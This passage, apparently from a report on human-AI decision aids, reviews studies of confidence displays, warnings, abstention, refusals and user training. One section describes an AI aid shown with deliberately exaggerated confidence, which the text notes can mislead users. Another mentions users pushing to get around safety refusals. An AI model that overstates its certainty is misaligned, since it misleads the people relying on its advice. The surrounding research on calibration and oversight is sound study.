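With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is unchanged. If β is 1 instead, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The researchers chose α and β with a statistical model of how earlier participants had reacted to advice. In the main experiment, exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with British participants, accuracy was on average 5.2 percentage points higher with exaggerated confidence than with the original values.

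The formula preserves the order of the cases, so the least certain advice still has the lowest displayed confidence. But when β is 1, advice no better than a coin toss is shown with 73% confidence, and a user who believes the numbers no longer sees any case as uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* reports that the exaggeration sometimes led people to wrong answers.

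Exaggeration is also likely to help less on unfamiliar cases. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, by 1.9 points at 79% and by 0.7 points at 75%. If the trend continued, the benefit would disappear at about 73%, and an aid could easily fall below that after a distribution shift. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use.

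In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose a way to influence people's use of advice without deceiving them. The aid shows which of a few ranges the score falls in instead of the exact score, and its designers choose the boundaries to offset people's biases. The simplest version is a warning, which uses two ranges and flags one of them. The boundary between them determines how many false alarms people see.

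### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore warnings. One programmer in the highlighting experiment, who recalled a probability highlight every two or three lines, said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The amount of highlighting can't fully explain this, because Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted almost the same number of characters in both versions, 205 and 203. Programmers acted on the highlights based on editing, which usually marked real problems. But those highlights were concentrated in one program, so they were also rarer in the other two.

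Ignoring warnings can be reasonable. Suppose that a check always reveals whether an answer is wrong. Checking is then worthwhile if

chance that the answer is wrong > cost of a check / cost of acting on a wrong answer

In the earlier example of a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15% of flagged answers and 5% of unflagged ones are wrong. If a check takes less than 5% of the time an error would waste, the user should check every answer, and if it takes more than 15%, they should check none. The warning affects the best decision only between those two figures. A pharmacist who needs one minute to check an answer and would lose ten minutes to an error, a ratio of 10%, should check only the flagged answers.

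If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls to about 8%. The pharmacist should now ignore the flags too, although the detector still catches 95% of unfamiliar cases. For a possible overdose, where an error would be far worse than an unnecessary check, 8% would be ample reason to check. The same false-alarm rate can therefore be too high for one use of an aid and acceptable for another.

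False alarms do harm when someone who has learned to skip routine warnings also skips one about a dangerous case. The experiments on search and code can't show how quickly this happens, since each participant did only three short tasks. The Michigan nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts and the Reddit moderators' request to shut down a model show that people on the job may stop tolerating alarms altogether. Showing cues only when trust seems misplaced, as Okamura and Yamada did, could reduce the number of warnings.

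### Trust in cases without a warning

A warning on some answers could lead people to trust the rest too much. If a detector misses an unfamiliar case, the user might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the advice is safe.

If warnings make people less likely to catch unflagged errors, that loss could outweigh the errors the warnings help them catch. In the detector example, about 82% of the aid's wrong answers carry no flag, mostly because the aid also makes mistakes on familiar cases. If people became ten percentage points less likely to catch each unflagged error, they would have to become about 47 points more likely to catch each flagged one to catch as many errors overall as before.

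*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. This is sensible if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but not in cases where it is confidently wrong. The same people generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about their own information. People can therefore work less on a case without trusting the aid too much.

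In the highlighting experiment, the editing-based highlights did not noticeably increase programmers' trust in the code left unmarked. Programmers kept 87.1% of that code, and the published averages imply that programmers without highlights kept about 87% of the same code. Programmers without highlights kept only 79.3% of all code, but that figure includes the parts most in need of correction, which the 87.1% figure leaves out.

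A more worrying result came from the base-7 program, where deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass all the tests but left an error in one special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight missed the remaining error, about the same proportion as in the other groups. Those three finished in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for programmers who missed it without highlights and 9.1 for those who missed it with probability highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these three programmers may have relied too much on the highlight, but three people are too few to tell.

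Other comparisons show no increase in trust. In the search experiment, people with color marks followed up on mostly correct, high-confidence answers at least as often as people without marks. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers also became warier of the answers without hedges. Neither experiment lasted long enough for people to learn that unflagged answers were usually right. Someone who learns this over months of use may stop checking unflagged answers, and would then be unprepared for an error stated confidently on an unfamiliar case.

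## What people do when the aid withholds its advice

A warning leaves doubtful advice on the screen, where it can still mislead. An aid that abstains leaves the user to decide the case alone. Developers usually estimate how well this will work by simulation. They collect people's answers without the aid and assume that people would give the same answers whenever the aid abstains. If c is the aid's coverage (the share of cases it answers), A is users' accuracy on those cases and H is their accuracy alone on the rest, the expected accuracy is

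cA + (1 − c)H

Suppose an aid answers 80% of cases, and users get 90% of those right with its advice and 70% of the others right alone. Their expected accuracy is 86%. Abstention can upset this estimate in three ways:

- People may decide the withheld cases differently. If their accuracy there fell from 70% to 63%, overall accuracy would fall by 1.4 points.
- People may treat the remaining advice differently. If their accuracy on answered cases fell only from 90% to 88%, overall accuracy would fall by 1.6 points, because there are four times as many of those cases.
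- People may stop using the aid. If they would get 80% of the answered cases right alone, overall accuracy would fall to 78%.

### Withholding one of several predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. As in the earlier experiment with heatmaps, the possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient can have more than one of these, so clinicians decided separately whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

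The 259 clinicians worked in nine US states, and each read nine descriptions based on real patients. They decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. A random group of 125 clinicians saw every score, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The researchers had used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the model's 135 scores (three for each of 45 patients) to withhold. Only about one in ten of those 28 was right.

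The table covers only the decisions to which those 28 scores applied. Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows don't combine exactly.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong scores shown | Same scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got the treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not get it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

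Compared with having no AI, accuracy was 12 points lower when people saw the wrong scores and seven points lower when the AI withheld them. The seven-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers compared each AI group only with the no-AI cases, so they did not test whether the five-point difference between showing and withholding the scores could also be due to chance.

Abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the model deferred, clinicians failed to treat 42% of the patients who had the condition, about the same share as when they saw its mostly wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. Still, for a hospital that already has such an aid, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table, where abstention looks better on unneeded treatments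 and about equal on missed ones.

The rise in missed treatments appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice. Their rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred, while the rate among clinicians who had used one rose from 35% to 37%. This comparison was exploratory, and only 37 of the clinicians who saw deferrals had used such tools. They were older and more often doctors, so something other than experience with AI may explain the difference.

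The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the change. The detector was also far better than a real one would be. A real detector would also withhold many correct scores that could have helped clinicians. The participants filled in an online survey and might decide more carefully with a patient in front of them.

### Reading silence as "nothing there"

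Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition. The display could encourage this, because showing a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure makes pneumonia come to mind more easily as the explanation. To prevent this misreading, the researchers required clinicians in the deferral group to select a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing, but the clinicians may not have kept it in mind.

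The results fit this explanation only partly. If clinicians had treated less often whenever a score was missing, unneeded treatments should also have fallen below the no-AI level. They fell from 36% to 28% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than doctors, but went from 40% to 43% among doctors. These estimates are all very uncertain. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so they did not all take a missing score as a sign that no treatment was needed.

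A missing score can be a reason to suspect disease more strongly. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have heart failure, and that a calibrated aid withholds its score whenever it puts the chance between 30% and 70%. If it withholds 20 scores and the chances for those patients average 50%, about ten of them have heart failure, half of all the patients who do. A doctor who took a missing score to mean "no heart failure" would miss all ten. If the aid instead abstains because a patient is unlike its training data, the missing score may be unrelated to whether the patient has heart failure, and the doctor should start from the usual 20%.

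### What to tell people about a withheld case

Telling people that the aid has deferred improves their decisions in some tasks. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs show no animal, because wind or heat has set off the camera. A model can remove most of the empty ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. With the researchers' settings, people would have to check about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000.

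The researchers recruited 198 people online, and each person judged whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and its best guess was right for half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The study states the averages for the first two messages and implies the averages for the other two.

| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
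|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| The model deferred, with its prediction | About 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took. When there was no notice, participants did not know that the model had deferred, so they may have assumed that the photograph was easy and looked less carefully. In that case, the notice would help less than the comparison suggests. The experiment had no group that worked without any AI.

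Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall because wrong predictions influenced people more than right ones. Compared with no message, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Where the model was right, people who saw no prediction already got about 66% of the photographs right, so a right prediction often matched what they already thought. Where the model was wrong, they got only about half right, and a wrong prediction could change more of their answers. Warnings that leave doubtful advice visible have this drawback, but it depends on how often the advice is right. If the model had been right on 80% of the deferred photographs instead of 50%, and the two effects had stayed the same, showing the prediction would have raised accuracy by about 2.3 points.

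The notice of deferral helped people judge the photographs, but clinicians missed more treatments when their aid deferred. One difference is that people answered a single question about each photograph, so a deferral left no other prediction to attract their attention, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some causes and not for others. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently.

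### How abstaining affects trust in later advice

Withholding some advice could make people trust the rest more, because the aid seems to answer only when it has something useful to offer. It could also make the aid seem less capable. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that the effect depended on how expert people considered themselves.

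Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right. The researchers recruited 600 people and analyzed responses from the 455 who passed their checks.

The researchers told one group that the AI would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when its advice would be "highly valuable". The second group saw the message "No advice available." on two of the third to sixth decisions. The researchers chose those two at random, so the message was unrelated to the case. The first group also saw two recommendations to switch to a good option other than their own.

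On each of the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups in the same way. It recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. They classed as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
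| Others who accepted later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Weighted by group size, the average acceptance rate is about 64% with or without abstention, so a company that tested abstention on all its users together would see no effect. The fall among the less confident majority could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. People's opinion of their own skill predicted how abstention affected them, but their actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not.

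Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a drop in acceptance of the advice more than it raised acceptance. On decisions where these people had first chosen a poor option, acceptance was similar before any advice was withheld or substituted, at 57% with constant advice and 61% with abstention. Afterwards the rates were 41% and 67%, respectively. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

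Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment, and that they get a rest when the AI abstains. In a questionnaire at the end, self-rated experts found the AI less demanding if it had sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). Other users found it equally demanding either way. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance differed.

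The comparison group may also have lost patience because its AI disagreed with people more often. During the first six decisions, the AI that always advised recommended a different option from the person's choice about three times on average, compared with once for the AI that abstained. Some of those recommendations were pointless because the person had already chosen a good option. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they could check this in only 55 people. The benefit may therefore come partly from leaving out useless advice, which is one purpose of abstention, rather than from silence itself.

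The AI's advice was always good, so the experiment can't show whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more wrong advice. On the last two decisions, these experts ended up with a good option 87% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 78% if it had not. For other users the figures were 85% and 90%. If an aid were sometimes wrong, people who became more accepting would follow more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice. This would help overall if abstention had removed most of the bad advice, but it could do harm on unfamiliar cases the detector missed.

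Withholding good advice also made people's choices worse right away. Over the third to sixth decisions, people ended up with a good option 83% of the time if the AI sometimes abstained and 91% if it always advised, though their first choices had been about equally good in both conditions.

### How people take a language model's "I'm unable to answer"

Early language models often avoided questions, while later ones almost always answered, possibly because people dislike getting no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people in the United States rate an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. The responses came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the answers were true, and half were false answers that the researchers had asked the models to write. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the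 questions, depending on the group. When it refused, some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence. Others also saw a reason, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

People were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. The published averages imply that false answers scored about 1.6 points higher than refusals on a five-point scale. Yet people rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, so they had some sense of which answers were wrong. Training a model on satisfaction ratings like these would reward guessing, as most tests do.

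Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare:

| | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

People did not rate the AI's other answers as more accurate or more confident when it sometimes refused to answer. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgment. Trusting the other answers more would have been a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with refusals, so half of the remaining answers were false however often the AI refused. In the finance experiment too, abstention did not clearly change people's confidence in the AI's recommendations.

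Satisfaction is also a different measure from decision quality. Participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a false answer. A nurse who asked about a drug dose and then learned that the answer was wrong might well have preferred a refusal.

### Whether people keep using an aid that refuses

Participants were dissatisfied with individual refusals but generally did not rate the AI lower overall. At the end, they rated it on qualities such as competence and usefulness, and on whether they intended to use it again. Nahar and colleagues combined these ratings into one score, which was about the same whether the AI had refused none, two or four of the questions. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones,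 so they may be among the users who most need the AI to refuse.

An intention stated after about 17 minutes is weak evidence of what people will do over months. Records of real conversations show what users do immediately after a refusal, but the available analysis concerns risky requests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared nearly identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. He obtained sufficiently precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue in seven combinations and had no clear effect in the other six.

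Simply comparing refused requests with answered ones would often have exaggerated the effect of refusals on continuation, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. The estimates also varied between groups of users of the same model. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the continuation rate by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests.

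When a model refuses a request on safety grounds, the user may feel judged or try to get around the refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of messages sent after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. People who learn that the model doesn't know the answer have less reason to feel judged or push back. Wording also matters for safety refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's reason for asking explained almost none.

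Failures to help may drive some people away permanently. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the customers who left for good did so after a single unhelpful exchange. That figure doesn't show how many of them would have left anyway. A company that judges its product by how long people keep chatting may still want it to abstain less and leave out hedges. But a pharmacist who reads that the model doesn't know about a drug interaction, closes the chat and looks it up in a reference book has used the refusal as intended.

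## Teaching people where an aid fails

Warnings and abstention both depend on software that recognizes doubtful cases. Developers can also teach users in advance where an aid tends to fail. A radiologist who has learned that a program designed for adults can mistake a healthy infant's thymus for disease doesn't need a warning on every infant's film. Such teaching works only if the aid's errors follow a pattern that people can learn.

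### Errors that follow a simple pattern

An aid's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes an input and the aid's output and returns "true" if the output is right and "false" if it is wrong. Users form their own idea of the boundary from the features they can see.

The boundary of an aid's competence is easier to learn when it is simple. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is a simple boundary, and adding "or for younger patients with low blood pressure" makes it more complex. A boundary is also harder to learn if it is partly random, for example if the aid gets some older patients with high blood pressure right. Errors can look random to users because they depend on something users can't see.

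The researchers tested this with the game in which players accept or reject the advice of an AI called Marvin. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Players earned less when the boundary had two parts instead of one, and generally less when the objects had more features. In one player's game, Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that color didn't matter.

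Random errors outside the pattern hurt players' decisions the most. When Marvin failed only on objects that fit the pattern, the share of players who chose the best action rose towards 100%, even if Marvin got 15% or 30% of those objects right. When it also failed on 15% of all other objects, the share stayed close to 50%. Players had less to gain from learning the pattern in that version, because accepting advice on the other objects earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4 cents.

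Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider giving up some of an aid's accuracy to make its errors easier to predict. Suppose one aid is always wrong on a recognizable 10% of cases and right on the rest, while another is wrong on a random 7%. A user who takes over the recognizable 10% and gets 80% of those cases right reaches 98% accuracy with the first aid. With the second, the same user can do no better than follow it, which gives 93% accuracy.

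### Lessons from chosen examples

Marvin's players had to learn from costly mistakes. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tried to teach people beforehand where a classifier fails. They assume that people decide by analogy. In their model, people apply the lesson of a studied example zᵢ to a new case z if the similarity K(z, zᵢ) is above a cutoff γᵢ, and otherwise follow their existing habits. Each example therefore covers a region of similar cases.

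Software picks the examples one at a time, always adding the one that would most reduce the errors of such a learner. If all the cases in each region call for the same action, this achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the error reduction possible with the same number of examples. The user then works through each example in four steps:

- The user answers a question or lets the AI answer it.
- The user sees the correct answer and the AI's answer.
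- The user sees two contrasting cases that mark out the region, along with ten typical words.
- The user writes down a rule, such as that the AI is bad at chemistry and flowers.

The researchers tested this on 150 people, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 studied nine chosen examples, another studied 18 examples picked by an older method, and a third had no lessons. In the test afterward, the AI was right on seven of 15 questions. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the taught groups had to rely on what they had learned.

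The hit rates and false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published averages if answering a question oneself counts as distrusting the AI. The score measures how closely the wording of an answer matches that of the correct answer.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with chosen examples | 49% | 40% | 58.2 |
| – those who wrote accurate rules | 53% | 39% | 62.8 |
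| – those who did not | 45% | 37% | 53.5 |
| Not taught, but saw the AI's answers | 61% | 39% | 57.6 |

Lessons made up for not seeing the AI's answers, but they did not make people good at choosing when to use it. The AI was right on 51% of the questions that people who had the lessons gave it, barely above the 47% expected from questions chosen at random. On the questions they answered themselves, people who had the lessons scored higher than those who had not (67.6 against 57.6).

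Only 25 of the 50 people taught with chosen examples wrote accurate rules, though the boundary was as clear as possible. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as saying the AI was good at "people" when it was good at questions about musicians. The older method did worse, with 14 of 50 people writing accurate rules and an overall score of 52.9. People who wrote accurate rules may also have been better readers to begin with, because they scored much higher on the questions they answered themselves (73.9 against 60.6).

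Software needs information about a learner's abilities and habits to choose good examples. In simulations with 30 examples, learners fell 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy when the software had this information. When it had none of it and the learners learned imperfectly, they fell 15.1 points short, little better than the 16.7 points without lessons. The software also lacked this information when it chose examples for the real participants.

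### Regions described in words

Many people struggled to put the pattern into words, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software do it in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They recorded how accurate people were alone and when using the AI's answers. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where changing people's habit of following or ignoring the AI would prevent the most errors. For example, if people follow the AI on all 100 images in a group, and the AI gets 60 right while people alone would get 80 right, the rule "ignore the AI here" prevents 20 errors.

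Next, the language model GPT-3.5 described each region from captions of cases inside and outside it. The software searched for an outside case that fit the description well and an inside case that fit it badly, and the model used them to revise the description. The model first described one region as highways at night in various weather. After the software found a busy city street at night that was outside the region but fit this description well, the model added that the highways were uncongested.

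Each lesson began with an example from the region. The user answered it and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, both accuracy figures for the region and a gallery of its cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw the recommendation for a case's region next to the AI's answer, much like a warning.

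| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised people's accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points. They then did better than both the AI and people working alone, which is called complementary performance. It is less certain that the descriptions in the lessons caused the improvement. Lessons with examples and feedback but no descriptions led to 80.4% accuracy, which is 2.2 points lower, and that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.9 points.

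The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5's explanations were convincing and it was much more accurate than people. Someone who learns that the AI is weak at algebra gains little if they are even weaker at it. Some descriptions were also too vague to help. One recommendation was to ignore the AI on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". The researchers' illustration shows this recommendation next to a correct answer about inherited traits.

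The algorithm also had trouble finding regions in images. When the researchers planted known regions in the data, the algorithm's scores for matching them were 0.06 and 0.08 on two sets of images and 0.41 on exam questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet lessons helped on images and not on exam questions, so whether lessons help must depend on more than how well the algorithm finds regions.

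### Telling users how the aid behaves

Developers who know where an aid fails can tell its users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Their 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. A third worked alone, a third had a mock AI, and a third had the same AI with descriptions of its behavior.

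Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For cases in the weak groups, the third set of people saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". These notes appeared beside the advice, so they were also warnings, but the reason they gave for doubt was that the case belonged to a known weak group.

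On reviews and birds, people who had the AI and descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. They were not more accurate on satellite images, where people alone were already right about 90% of the time. People with descriptions outperformed both the AI and people alone only on birds. Adding descriptions to the AI made no statistically significant overall difference in any task.

Descriptions of the AI's mistakes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers that the AI confused. People who had the AI without these descriptions identified the birds less accurately than people without any AI, and adding the descriptions removed this loss. Someone told that the AI confuses two particular birds can also infer which answer to give instead.

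On reviews, people did no better in the groups where the AI was weak when they saw the descriptions. Each review was either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time would make them right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every review covered by a description and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The participants scored below the 73% that the AI got on its own. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

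People also seemed to rely more on the AI for cases without a description. That helped here because the AI was right on 95% of them, but it would do harm if the AI had a weakness in those cases that the developers had not discovered.

### An exercise in finding faults

Practice at criticizing an aid can make people too suspicious of it. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. For each review, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before an exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight reviews in each set.

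In the exercise, most participants corrected the highlights on eight reviews and judged whether the AI's advice was right. They then learned what they had missed. A control group of 57 judged the same reviews without this feedback. The table shows how the people who did the exercise changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI when they were wrong and it was right | 38% | 30% |
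| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, people used less of the AI's good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. The exercise may have given them too low an opinion of the AI, because its advice was wrong on half of the eight reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of the others. Participants already underestimated the AI before the exercise, when they thought on average that it had been right on about six reviews out of ten. People who rely on an aid too little need to be taught where it is strong.

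However, the evidence that the exercise caused the decline is weak. Across the groups that did the exercise, only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and the control group in how much reliance or accuracy changed. Tiredness or differences between the two sets of reviews may therefore explain some of the decline.

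### Lessons about how AI works

Other lessons teach machine learning in general. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied this approach in people without technical training. Knowing how a model works doesn't necessarily help someone decide which answers to doubt. In the animal and crowd experiment, for example, videos about the model made people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

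In the study *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had learned how the assistant works accepted more of the faulty suggestions than those who had learned what it does, and their finished letters contained more errors. Most people in both groups noticed errors in the suggestions but dealt with them differently, so noticing an error did not always keep it out of the letter.

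Lessons on how to use a language model may be more helpful. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, report that a lesson in AI literacy improved how middle-school students monitored, evaluated and adjusted their use of a language model in a science task. Students can learn to do this without knowing which questions the model tends to get wrong, which may be an advantage when nobody has that information.

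### Failures that nobody has listed

Lessons about particular weaknesses can cover only those that someone has found. The 2023 method looks for regions among cases with known answers. Cabrera and colleagues took their weak groups of reviews and satellite images from published findings about model errors, and chose birds of the same family because they are hard to tell apart. Out-of-distribution cases are often of a kind that nobody has collected or tested. For example, a lesson in 2019 could not have covered the effect of COVID-19 on sepsis alerts. A list of weaknesses can also go out of date when the developer updates the aid.

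More general lessons might help people with some failures that haven't been listed. In the bird experiment, one person who had seen no descriptions worked out that the AI recognized the main type of bird but could get the subtype wrong. The descriptions named only particular pairs, while this rule explained both weak groups and would also apply to similar birds that the AI's developers had never tested. One comment doesn't show that people can usually find such rules, but it suggests that lessons should explain what the known failures have in common.

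The EU's AI Act also focuses on failures that developers know about or can foresee. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that cover the system's limitations, expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its relevant limitations, watch for unexpected performance and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

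These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 at the latest for the second, so a hospital or employer has to check which date in the current text of the Act applies to its system. Even full compliance would not guarantee that overseers recognize a case outside the system's competence. A label saying that a program is only for adults would alert a doctor to the problem with an infant's X-ray, but not with an adult's X-ray from a hospital where nobody has tested the program.
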